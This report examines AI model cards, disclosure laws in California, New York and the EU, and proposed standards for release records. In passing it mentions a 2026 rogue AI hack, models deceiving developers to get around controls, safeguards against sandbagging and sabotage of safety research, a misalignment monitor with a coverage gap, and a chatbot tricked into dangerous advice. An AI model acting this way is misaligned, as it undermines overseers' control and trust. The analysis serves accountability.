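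### How many requests it takes to find a rare safeguard

Some changes are so rare that random testing is hopeless. Anthropic's hidden Fable 5 safeguard affected an estimated 0.03% of traffic. The chance that a random request misses it is therefore 0.9997, and the chance that n independent requests all miss it is 0.9997ⁿ. For a 95% chance of meeting it at least once, that figure has to fall to 0.05:

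n = ln(0.05) / ln(0.9997) ≈ 9,985

An auditor would need about 10,000 requests to be likely to see an affected answer. With the 250 requests that Gao and colleagues used for a standard test, the chance of seeing one would have been only 7%. By the same formula, an auditor would need far fewer requests to detect the Sonnet 4 fault, if it affected requests at random.

| Share of requests affected | Requests for a 95% chance of meeting it once |
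|---|---|
| 16% (Sonnet 4 fault, at its peak) | 18 |
| 0.8% (Sonnet 4 fault, at first) | 373 |
| 0.03% (hidden Fable 5 safeguard) | 9,985 |

An auditor who encountered the safeguard would also have had to recognise it, and one weakened answer among 10,000 looks like chance. The safeguard was there from the first day, so there were no earlier answers to compare with. The natural comparison was Mythos 5, but only vetted users had access to it.

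Targeted testing takes far fewer requests. If the safeguard acted on 30% of requests about training frontier models, nine such requests would have had a 96% chance of triggering it at least once. But the auditor would have needed the card to know which subject to ask about. Now that the safeguard is visible, the same nine requests could also confirm that it exists.

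## What the law requires a developer to publish

Outsiders can detect some changes to a running model, but they can't make its developer explain them. Governments can, and they have begun to do so for the largest models. California has required developers to publish safety information about such models since January 2026, and New York will do so from January 2027. The European Union's own rules took effect in August 2025, and it gained the power to fine developers under those rules in August 2026. A model card can now serve as a legal document, although much of what developers must prepare goes to officials rather than customers.

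### Which models California's law covers

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, became law on September 29, 2025. It took effect on January 1, 2026, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026).

California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, including those used in any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Anyone who trains such a model, or starts to, is a frontier developer. If the developer and its affiliates together had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, it is a large frontier developer and has more duties.

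Computing power is only a rough guide to a model's danger. OpenAI treats GPT-6 Luna as "High" capability in biology and cybersecurity, but SB 53 doesn't require a report on it if its training used fewer than 10²⁶ calculations. Outsiders can't tell whether the law covers a model unless they know how much computing power the developer used. The legislature seems to have anticipated this, because it requires California's Department of Technology to recommend any changes to the definitions by January 1, 2027, and every year after that. The department must consider whether people other than the developer can check who is covered.

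### What a developer must publish at launch

A frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model. Deploying a model means making it available to someone outside the company for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. A limited release to customers therefore counts, but giving METR access to test a model does not. The law has no exception for models labelled "experimental". Google gave that label as its reason for releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card in 2025.

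| Developer | Contents of the report |
|---|---|
| Every frontier developer | Its website, a way to contact it, the release date, languages, kinds of output, intended uses and general restrictions on use |
| Large frontier developers, in addition | Summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, how far outside evaluators were involved and other steps taken under the safety framework |

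A developer can put all this in a model card or system card, and could comply with a far shorter document than the 319-page card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. SB 53 doesn't explicitly require the developer to identify the tested checkpoint, describe the harness, list the safeguards in each product or keep a change log. Publishing most of the details that let a reader compare a card with a product is still voluntary.

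A large developer must also publish a safety framework, follow it and review it at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. This requirement covers the revision that OpenAI promised in August 2026, so readers should get written reasons for any material change to the rules it uses to decide on releases.

SB 53 requires no public report on a model that a developer never releases, such as GPT-6.1 Astra. But large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. The state may therefore have some information about a cancelled model, but the public can't obtain these summaries through a records request.

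### Redactions and misleading statements

Developers may remove information from the published documents to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. Public.law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* says they must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. The rule applies only to documents the law requires. OpenAI's full Safeguards Report on Astra probably isn't one of them, because SB 53 requires only summaries.

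SB 53 also prohibits a frontier developer from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. A large frontier developer also may not mislead people about whether it follows its own framework. A launch announcement or social media post could violate these rules, as could a model card. The law excuses a statement made in good faith only if it was also reasonable in the circumstances, so an honest but careless claim could still be a violation.

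The definition of catastrophic risk is narrow. It means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident also has to involve one of the following:

- Expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- A cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight
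- A model that evades the control of its developer or user

### Penalties and the problem of checking

*Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* (Public.law) sets a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Only California's Attorney General can sue for it. The penalty applies to a large frontier developer that fails to publish a required document, makes a banned statement, fails to report an incident or doesn't follow its own framework. Smaller frontier developers have duties under SB 53 but face no fine under this section, which doesn't mention them. Even for a company that only just counts as large, $1 million is less than 0.2% of annual revenue, so bad publicity is probably a stronger deterrent than a single fine.

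*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes the idea behind SB 53, which is that the state trusts companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies check their claims. The checking is less developed so far. SB 53 gives officials no specific power to test a model, and the report concludes that California needs to strengthen its system for evaluating AI.

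Employees may be the best check for now, because they can see which checkpoint the company tested and what the decision-makers knew, which outsiders usually can't. SB 53 forbids companies from retaliating against staff who work on the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a violation to the Attorney General.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act closely follows California's SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 but thought it was not specific enough. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that she signed amendments on March 27, 2026, to align the act with SB 53. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027.

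The amended text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, has the same thresholds for computing power and revenue as SB 53. It also has the same launch report requirement, redaction rule, ban on misleading statements and good-faith exception. The table shows the main differences.

| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Describes how the developer approaches each required subject | Describes "in detail" how the developer handles each one |
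| Critical safety incidents | Report within 15 days | Report within 72 hours |
| Registration | None | Large developers file a disclosure statement and renew it every two years |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |

New York also authorises an office in its Department of Financial Services to write detailed rules and consider further publication requirements. This power could matter more to readers of model cards than the larger fines. Without a new statute, the office might, for example, require developers to state which checkpoint they tested.

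New York has started preparing to enforce the RAISE Act. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that registration opened on November 10 and that Attorney General Letitia James announced a dedicated unit a week later. According to StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026), the unit will also investigate potential harms and help develop policy. Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares it with the other two.

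### Federal attempts to displace state law

On December 11, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) says the order targets laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard". Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026) warns that the Justice Department could challenge the RAISE Act. But an executive order can't repeal a state law, so the department would have to win in court.

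Congress could override the state laws. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill that would do so for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* reports that states couldn't make or enforce laws "targeting the development of AI models" during that period. Large developers would still have to disclose catastrophic risks under the draft, but a federal report might contain less than the state laws require. A safety group quoted by Roll Call thought the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

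### The European Union's rules

The EU's AI Act (2024) covers general-purpose models offered in the EU, wherever the developer is based. Its documentation rules took effect on August 2, 2025, but developers of models already on the market before that date have until August 2, 2027 to comply. A developer must document how it trained and tested the model, keep the documentation up to date, and provide it on request to national authorities or the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. It must also give businesses that build on the model enough information to understand what the model can and can't do.

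The Act requires developers to publish much less. The main document they must publish is a summary of the content they used for training, like the one the AI Accountability Lab found for GPT-5.6 Luna.

The Act sets stricter duties for models with "systemic risk". It presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of California's threshold. Developers must evaluate these models, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) explains how a developer can meet these duties. Signing it is voluntary, and a developer can comply with the Act in other ways. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025, xAI accepted only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused.

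Two documents in the Code overlap with a model card.

| | Model Documentation Form | Model Report |
|---|---|---|
| Contents | Versions covered, release date, size, intended uses, training process and data, computing power, energy use | Description of the model, tests, safeguards, outside assessments and the reasons for accepting the remaining risk |
| Who sees it | The AI Office and national authorities on request; businesses that build on the model get some parts | The AI Office, normally by launch |
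| When it changes | When relevant information changes; the developer keeps old versions for ten years | When something materially undermines the reasons for accepting the risk; usually at least every six months for the developer's most capable models |

The form would resolve several questions that readers of cards struggle with. It has a field for the names of the public versions it covers, which could have shown whether GPT-5.4 Pro belonged with GPT-5.4 Thinking. It also has a field for evidence of the model's authenticity where available, such as a file hash or an endpoint address. An updated Model Report must include a change log with the reasons for the changes.

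Customers seldom see any of this. The Code only encourages developers to consider publishing information from the form. They have to publish a summary of the Model Report if doing so is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they can leave out sensitive details. A developer could therefore give the AI Office a thorough file and its customers a vague model card without breaking the AI Act.

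The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026. It can demand documents, test a model, and require the developer to reduce a risk or withdraw the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million, compared with California's $1 million.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

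OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, on February 5, 2026, five weeks after SB 53 took effect. It was the first model the company treated as "High" capability in cybersecurity. Fortune (2026) reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged OpenAI had broken its own safety framework. The framework requires special safeguards to prevent models with high cyber risk from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The group said OpenAI didn't appear to have put these safeguards in place before the release.

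OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but admitted that the wording was "ambiguous". It said it had clarified its intent in the model's safety report. Fortune explained that, under that report, a model needs the extra safeguards only if high cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy.

This is a sensible way to think about the risk, because a model that can't work independently for long has less opportunity to sabotage anything. But the judgment then depends on how autonomous the model is. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026) promotes the model for "long-running tasks that involve research, tool use, and complex execution". A model can work on long tasks under a user's direction without being independent, so OpenAI could be right on both points. A reader would still want evidence that the model fell short of the relevant kind of autonomy.

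A card for one model was also an odd place to clarify the framework. If the clarification materially changed the rule, SB 53 required OpenAI to publish a revised framework and a justification within 30 days. If it only explained what the rule had always meant, the framework had been too unclear for outsiders to check the release against it.

The good-faith exception may not settle the matter, because SB 53 applies it only to misleading statements and has no similar exception for failing to follow a framework. OpenAI's best defence is that it followed its framework on a reasonable reading of an ambiguous sentence. If courts accept such defences, developers will have a reason to write vague frameworks. New York's requirement to describe the framework "in detail" might discourage this.

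Some serious events fall outside SB 53. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that the law didn't cover the 2026 OpenAI hack, probably because of how it defines a critical safety incident. A loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury. A model's deception of its developer to get around controls can count without any injury, but only if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, considers the gap a mistake.

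On November 12, 2026, online-safety and consumer groups sued five AI companies to halt further development, according to LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). They were asking for far more than a corrected model card. A customer with a complaint about a card can report it to the Attorney General but can't collect SB 53's penalties, and the RAISE Act gives private citizens no right to sue.

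### When an updated model needs a new report

California and New York both require a new report before or when a developer deploys a "substantially modified version" of a frontier model. Neither law defines the phrase, but large developers have to explain in their safety frameworks how they decide whether a version qualifies. A reader who suspects a missing report can start with the framework that applied on the date of the update.

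A new checkpoint with much greater capabilities is the clearest case of a substantial modification, even if the developer keeps the old name. Subtler updates are harder to classify. If a developer today released something like the flattering version of GPT-4o from April 2025, it could argue that flattery has little to do with catastrophic risk, so the modification wasn't substantial. The law might not require a new report, even though customers would notice a big change.

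Changes to the configuration probably don't require a new report either. The model itself stayed the same when Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort in Claude Code and when it added a classifier to Fable 5 before the July relaunch. A developer that removed a classifier its framework relied on could violate SB 53 by breaking that framework, even if it owed no new report. Neither state law specifically requires a developer to tell customers that an old endpoint now leads to a different model.

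Pro modes probably use the same weights with more computation, so a developer could argue in California that it hasn't modified the model. The EU Code, by contrast, specifically lists more computation, along with further training and new tools, as a change that can require an updated Model Report. If the developer makes such a change deliberately, it has to finish the update before offering the changed model in the EU. But the updated report goes to the AI Office, so customers may not learn about it.

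### Whether a wrong score or a missing safeguard is misleading

Most wrong benchmark scores fall outside SB 53 because they have nothing to do with catastrophic risk. These probably include the mathematics and health scores that OpenAI changed after launching Astra. A wrong hacking score could be covered, for example if a developer reported that its model was below the threshold for dangerous cyber capability when the correct result would have put it above. That would be a false statement about catastrophic risk, and almost certainly a material one.

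An accurate score can also mislead if it comes from a model other than the one released. Before SB 53, OpenAI ran o1's danger tests on an earlier, weaker checkpoint. A large developer that did this today without disclosing it would take a legal risk, especially if it used the low scores to argue that the released model was safe. Naming the tested checkpoint next to the result would remove much of that risk.

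Good faith would probably excuse many honest mistakes, such as a misconfigured test, if the developer had taken reasonable care. The outcome is less clear if the developer discovers the mistake and leaves the old figure online. SB 53 doesn't explicitly require a developer to correct a transparency report. The Attorney General could argue that continuing to promote the figure repeats the statement, while the company could reply that the statement was reasonable when first published.

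The ban applies to statements, so leaving a safeguard out of an announcement is a violation only if the omission makes the rest of the announcement misleading. Anthropic came close to this when it left Fable 5's safeguard on frontier AI development out of the announcement. That safeguard arguably concerned catastrophic risk, but a case against the company would be weak, because the card covered the safeguard and the omission didn't make Fable seem safer than it was.

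The opposite mistake, such as advertising a protection against cyberattacks that is missing from one of the developer's APIs, would be more serious because a business might rely on it and add none of its own. OpenAI avoided this problem with Astra by disclosing the gaps in its new monitor's coverage.

In the EU, the Commission can fine a developer for giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a formal request. That provision doesn't cover a wrong score in a launch announcement. But the technical documentation must include test results, and the Commission, unlike customers, has the right to request them and compare them with the public figures.

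## Writing a release record that outsiders can check

A developer can obey the laws in California and New York without telling customers which checkpoint it tested or what it has edited since launch. It could volunteer these details, most of which would fit in one sentence or one line of a table. The table below lists what a release record should contain and gives, for each item, a case where it would have exposed a problem or made the problem easier to judge.

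| Item | What the developer should write | Case |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | The exact name and endpoint of every model and mode on sale, and the products each one runs in | GPT-5.4 Pro |
| Checkpoint | The checkpoint behind each result and, if it isn't the released one, why the result carries over | o1 |
| Scores | Reasoning effort, harness, number of items and runs, and error range | GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 |
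| Safeguards and defaults | What sets off each safeguard, what happens next, in which products, and whether the user gets a notice | Claude Fable 5 |
| Access | Who gets the model, in which product and from what date | GPT-6 Astra for Plus subscribers |
| Change log | One log for the announcement and the card, with the old value, the new value and the reason | GPT-6 Astra's launch scores |
| Old versions | A permanent address for every version the developer has published | The footnote removed from the Fable 5 card |
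| Service changes | Dated notice of changes to weights, system prompts, default settings and endpoints | GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Code |
| Outside check | Who checked what, on which version and for how long | o3 on FrontierMath |

The identity entry should also include a file hash of the weights, which commits the developer to one particular file. If an auditor gets access months later, the developer can't pass off a newer checkpoint as the original. Customers can't use the hash directly because they never see the weights.

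### Why a score needs its settings

Developers are furthest from this standard in how they report scores. *Evaluation Cards* covers 50,461 combinations of a model, a test and a scoring rule, and 96.5% of them lack at least one setting that an outsider would need to rerun the test. Reports on tests of agents always omit the plan for the test and the limits on each run. *Evaluation Cards* also compares 180 cases where a developer and an outside party both reported results for the same model and test. The outside parties supplied 16.6% of the basic settings on average, and the developers supplied none.

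These figures may slightly understate how much developers disclose. The project collects many of its results from leaderboards and through automatic converters, which could miss a setting that a company disclosed in a footnote. But a buyer comparing models could easily miss the same footnote.

A test's conclusion can depend on a setting that the release record leaves out. In *Position*, Vladimirova, Franceschi and Issenhuth (2026) tested a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for stereotypes about Christian and Muslim men and women by counting how often stereotyped words appeared in four kinds of writing task. The rate exceeded a 5% warning line for all four groups when the model continued a story, but stayed below it for all four when the model wrote a personnel memo. Depending on which of these two tasks an auditor used, they could truthfully report that the model failed or passed for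 every group.

Vladimirova and colleagues want evaluators to publish the types of prompt they used, the number of samples, the uncertainty in the results and how they treated refusals. Evaluators would also identify the safety layers and default settings of the service people use, since results from the bare model may not apply to that service. The proposal covers only fairness, but the same details would help outsiders check almost any score in a model card.

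### STREAM: a detailed standard for one kind of test

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes 28 criteria for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities. The criteria cover what the test measures, how the developer built and graded it, which model version was tested, which safeguards were on, how the model performed, how people performed, and how the developer interpreted the result. A grader gives a report one point for each criterion it meets, half a point for each it partly meets, and nothing for the rest.

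The criterion on model versions would have helped with o1. A developer that tests a version other than the released one must estimate how much the two differ in capability to get full marks. It could run both on a test that isn't too easy for either, or explain how the later training differed. OpenAI described o1's later improvements as incremental but gave no measurement.

STREAM also requires the developer to put everything in one document. If the inventors of a test published scores for human experts, the developer gets no credit unless it repeats those scores in its own card. This makes cards longer, but readers don't have to search several papers to find out whether 40% is a good score.

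McCaslin and colleagues consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. They then had five people score two recent model reports using a near-final version of the standard, and clarified wording that caused trouble. This tested whether people could apply the standard, but not whether developers who follow it write better cards.

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied STREAM to the reports for o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They judged 23 of the criteria relevant. Eight of these were fully met by at least one report, and another eight were partly met by at least one. No report met the remaining seven, which include giving a sample question, fully describing how the testers got the best performance out of the model, and stating what result would have changed the company's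 conclusion.

The reporting on individual tests was worse than these totals suggest. OpenAI at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one o3 test, but only 8 of 22 for another. Google met no more than 5 of 19 for any Gemini test. The companies could therefore improve a lot just by copying one another. For a virology test, Google included error ranges but left out the human scores, while OpenAI and Anthropic did the reverse.

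That virology test also shows how leaving out a detail can mislead readers. OpenAI used a version in which the model picks one correct answer, and both o1 and o3 scored 59%, so o3 seemed no more capable. SecureBio, which designed the test, later ran the harder version it recommends, in which the model has to find every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. OpenAI couldn't have followed the recommendation, because SecureBio published it after the o3 card came out. But if the card had included a sentence about the easier format, readers would have known that the tie might not mean much.

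Reed and colleagues acknowledge that their study covered three reports, all from before STREAM existed, and that deciding whether a company has met a criterion takes some judgement. STREAM measures only the quality of the reporting, so a developer could get full marks for a thorough description of a bad test.

### The AI Transparency Atlas: scoring by machine

STREAM is slow to apply because it requires trained readers. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) describes a much cheaper system that covers more subjects in less depth. A program searches the web for a developer's documentation on each subject. Three language models then independently label what it finds as detailed, merely mentioned or absent, and the majority label is used. Scoring 50 models cost less than $3.

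The score is out of 100, including 25 points for safety tests, 20 for critical risks such as weapons and hacking, and 15 for training data. xAI, Microsoft and Anthropic scored around 80%, while most developers scored below 60%. The largest losses were on deception, where the 50 models together lost 148 of the 200 available points, or 74%. They lost 62% of the points for hallucinations and 58% for child safety.

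These results are useful for finding subjects that developers neglect, but a buyer shouldn't rely on the total.

Mamirov and colleagues report no comparison between the models' labels and those of human readers, so the labels' error rate is unknown. Their text also mentions 23 subsections, while the scoring table lists 36. The bigger problem is that the Atlas rewards detail whether or not it is true, so a developer could describe tests of the wrong checkpoint at length and lose no points. The model's version and version history are worth three points in total. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which uses different criteria, gave xAI 14 out of 100 in the same year.

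The Atlas found 947 different section names in 100 model cards from Hugging Face, including 97 for usage information. It recommends a common format with 20 to 30 standard fields that software can read. A customer could then compare two cards, or two versions of one card, in seconds.

### Blueprints of Trust: a card that changes with the product

*Blueprints of Trust*, by authors at the software company Red Hat, treats the card as part of the product's code. Each time engineers build a new version, a program collects the model version, safeguard settings and test results, then writes and signs the card. Each safety problem gets a permanent number, much as known software flaws do. A company can also block a release automatically if, for example, the card lists a hazard but not what the company has done about it.

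The paper illustrates this with an imaginary health chatbot. Users trick it into giving dangerous advice by asking about celebrity wellness trends. The engineers strengthen a filter, change the system prompt and publish version 1.3 of the card, which lists the hazard's number, the fix and the sections affected. Customers would have found a record like this very useful during the Claude Code episode.

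But the example shows how such a log could fail. The entry for version 1.2 records an adjustment to "model parameters" to make the chatbot faster, with a note that the change affected no safety components. It doesn't name the parameters or include test results from before and after. Anthropic lowered Claude Code's reasoning effort for a similar reason, and the answers got worse. The chatbot's incident report is behind an internal link, so outsiders couldn't read it.

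The evidence for the proposal is this invented case and some demonstration code. The proposal also lets each company choose how much to disclose, so a company could keep an up-to-date card with very little in it.

| Item | STREAM | AI Transparency Atlas | Blueprints of Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint tested | Yes, with any difference from the released model | Model version only | Model version only |
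| Settings for each score | Yes | No | Partly |
| Safeguards | Those active during the test | In general terms | Yes, with each change |
| Dated access terms | No | No | No |
| Log of changes | No | Version history, worth one point | Yes, but no rule on old scores |
| Outside check | For details the developer withholds | Credit for reporting red teaming | No requirement |

### Proposals for an outside check

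Outside checks are rare. According to *Evaluation Cards*, 98.2% of the model and test pairs in its collection have results from only one party. In 94 of the 181 cases where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the project's 5% threshold. Different settings could explain many of these gaps. This is another reason to publish the settings, because without them an auditor who gets a lower score can't tell whether the developer made a mistake or ran a different test.

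McCaslin and colleagues propose a limited audit in which the developer gives sensitive details to an independent body, such as a government AI security institute, and prints that body's statement in the card. Reed and colleagues suggest using the same arrangement to confirm that testers made a serious effort to bring out a model's abilities. A related proposal, Audit Cards, would have evaluators report their working conditions, including their computing resources, their access to data and whether anyone reviewed their work.

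An auditor of an AI release should choose some of the tests without the developer's help. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (2026) examines how forensic laboratories validate software that interprets DNA evidence. One laboratory used the developer's documentation to guide the design of its study of a new version, and deliberately didn't retest behaviour it considered irrelevant. This saves time, but if the documentation omits a change, the laboratory may not test it.

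### A sample amendment entry

Vincent Sunn Chen told Forlini that companies should report what changed when they revise a score. An amendment entry should do at least that, covering the checkpoint, the time and computing power allowed, the harness and the grading.

Two research papers suggest further fields for a release record. *Rollout Cards* (2026), a proposed standard for research on agents, requires a versioned rule for each reported number, with its settings and a list of the data it left out. *Stream Assembly Is an Uncontrolled Treatment in Streaming Intrusion-Detection Benchmarks* (2026) comes with a correction log that lists the claims each correction invalidates. Listing these claims is especially useful for launch announcements, where several sentences may rely on one score.

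The entry below applies this to the hallucination rate in the GPT-6 Astra announcement. "OpenAI only" marks what outsiders can't fill in.

| Field | First change | Second change |
|---|---|---|
| Document and test | Launch announcement, internal hallucination benchmark | The same |
| Time (Eastern) | September 3, 2026, between 3:11 and 5:20 p.m. | Between 5:20 p.m. on September 3 and 8:12 p.m. on September 4 |
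| Exact time and person responsible | OpenAI only | OpenAI only |
| GPT-6 Astra, old and new value | 4.2% to 2% | 2% to 4.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, old and new value | 12.2% to 9.4% | 9.4% to 12.2% |
| Reason for this change | OpenAI only | OpenAI only |
| Checkpoint, reasoning effort, harness and grading, before and after | OpenAI only | OpenAI only |
| Number of items and runs, error range | OpenAI only | OpenAI only |
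| Effect on the comparison | Sol's rate goes from 2.9 to 4.7 times Astra's | Sol's rate returns to 2.9 times Astra's |
| Copy of the old version | Archived snapshot, 2:23 p.m. | Archived snapshot, 5:20 p.m. |

The entry is half empty, but it still shows that both models' rates fell and then rose together, which suggests that OpenAI changed something about the test or its grading rather than about one model. The second edit restored the original figures, so at least one of the two edits was probably a mistake.

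The comparison matters because OpenAI writes in the announcement that Astra is "three times less likely" than Sol to misrepresent its capabilities. If that claim refers to this test, it matches the original figures but not the republished ones. Listing the affected claims in an entry would have reminded OpenAI to check it.

OpenAI could settle whether the change needs much explaining by publishing the number of items. With 100 items, a rate of 4.2% has a standard error of about two percentage points, so a fall to 2% could easily be chance. With 5,000 items, the standard error is about 0.3 points, and the same fall would be very unlikely to be chance.

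OpenAI lists no change to this test in the card's log, and the log's first entry is dated September 9. A single log for both documents would have put the score changes where readers of the card already look.

### Would fuller disclosure make safeguards easier to evade?

Anthropic justified hiding a Fable 5 safeguard by arguing that people can probe a visible one. That is a good reason not to explain exactly what triggers the safeguard, and it may sometimes justify not notifying users when it triggers, but it is a poor reason to leave the safeguard out of the announcement. A sentence there saying that the model gives weaker help with a certain subject would let customers use another model for that work, and it would tell an attacker little. A visible refusal is still fairer to users, because the announcement wouldn't tell them which of their answers the safeguard had weakened.

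*Blueprints of Trust* responds to the wider worry about helping attackers by pointing to open-source software. Critics once feared that publishing code would help attackers, but it also helped defenders find and fix flaws sooner. The paper proposes publishing a system's design and general hazards while keeping filter thresholds and working attacks private. The comparison with software is imperfect, because engineers can often patch a code flaw precisely, while a trick that gets around a model's training may work in many variations. This difference strengthens the case for keeping attacks private, but not for hiding test settings or old scores.

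Helping rivals is a smaller concern. Reed and colleagues acknowledge that prompts and tools that bring out a model's best performance can be commercially valuable. But competitors gain almost nothing from knowing the number of questions in a test, the date of a checkpoint or the reason for a correction. None of the recommended items requires a developer to reveal how it trained the model.

### Would it take too long, or bury readers in detail?

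Developers finish cards under pressure, often while the model is still changing. But most of the recommended details exist before anyone writes the card, because engineers can't run a test without choosing a checkpoint, a harness and a reasoning effort. McCaslin and colleagues provide a three-page template, and when they wrote sample answers for their criteria, they found that a few sentences were often enough. Software could fill in many fields, as Blueprints of Trust proposes.

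Some items take time, especially outside checks and error ranges from repeated runs. A developer that can't finish them by launch could mark them as missing and give a date for adding them. But if the release decision depends on a result, such as an outside test needed to show that the model is safe, the developer should wait for it before launching.

Length is a more serious problem. Anthropic disclosed Fable 5's fourth safeguard on page 13 of a 319-page card, and many customers would never have read that far. The answer is to publish the same record at two levels of detail. Evaluation Cards first shows readers a plain-language summary and also offers a research view with the technical settings. Where settings are missing, the research view lists them, while the summary states only that nobody has documented how the testers prompted the model. The policy specialists interviewed for the project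 wanted short takeaways like this, but the project interviewed only 12 people and hasn't yet tested systematically how well readers use the two views.

OpenAI published a short safety overview of Astra alongside the full card, and its seven points include the bad news about monitoring. But a short summary gives the developer more control over what readers notice. In the fourth point, OpenAI announces broad monitoring for misaligned behaviour without mentioning the gap in the Chat Completions API. A summary should list every safeguard, the products that lack it, and any important result from a version other than the released one.

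A complete change log could become unreadable, but developers can avoid this by sorting entries by their effect. Changes to a conclusion, a safeguard or a level of risk would go at the top, changed scores below them, and spelling corrections in a separate list. A developer might misjudge an edit or play it down, but readers could check the entry against permanent copies of old versions.

Readers also have to avoid punishing developers for keeping a log. According to the intrusion-detection paper, the number of incidents in its log is not a measure of quality. A company with 40 logged corrections may be more careful than one with none. If journalists and customers judge companies by the number of entries, companies will record fewer.

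### What to publish and what to show an auditor

A developer can avoid most of the conflict between openness and security by publishing the facts that readers need and showing the sensitive evidence to an auditor.

| Subject | Public | For an auditor in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Names, dates, file hash, checkpoint tested | Access to the tested and released checkpoints |
| Tests | Settings, number of items, error range, a sample question | Full questions, dangerous answers, complete prompts |
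| Safeguards | Subject, effect, products covered, whether users get a notice | Detection rules, thresholds, known ways around them |
| Amendments | Old value, new value, date, reason | Records of the original and repeated runs |
| Release decision | Date, decision-makers, recommendation and conditions | The full safety case, including details that could help attackers |

Even a test about biological weapons can have a public sample question. McCaslin and colleagues invented an example and blacked out the pathogen, the genetic change and the laboratory steps. Readers can still see that the model has to write a detailed protocol and that the question is about average in difficulty for the test.

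The auditor's statement should specify which versions it covers, how much time and access the auditor had, and anything the auditor asked for but didn't get. Apollo's results for Astra are much easier to interpret because the card discloses that the testing lasted three days. The auditor also needs the right to publish an unfavourable conclusion, because if the developer can veto the statement, readers will see only the audits that went well.
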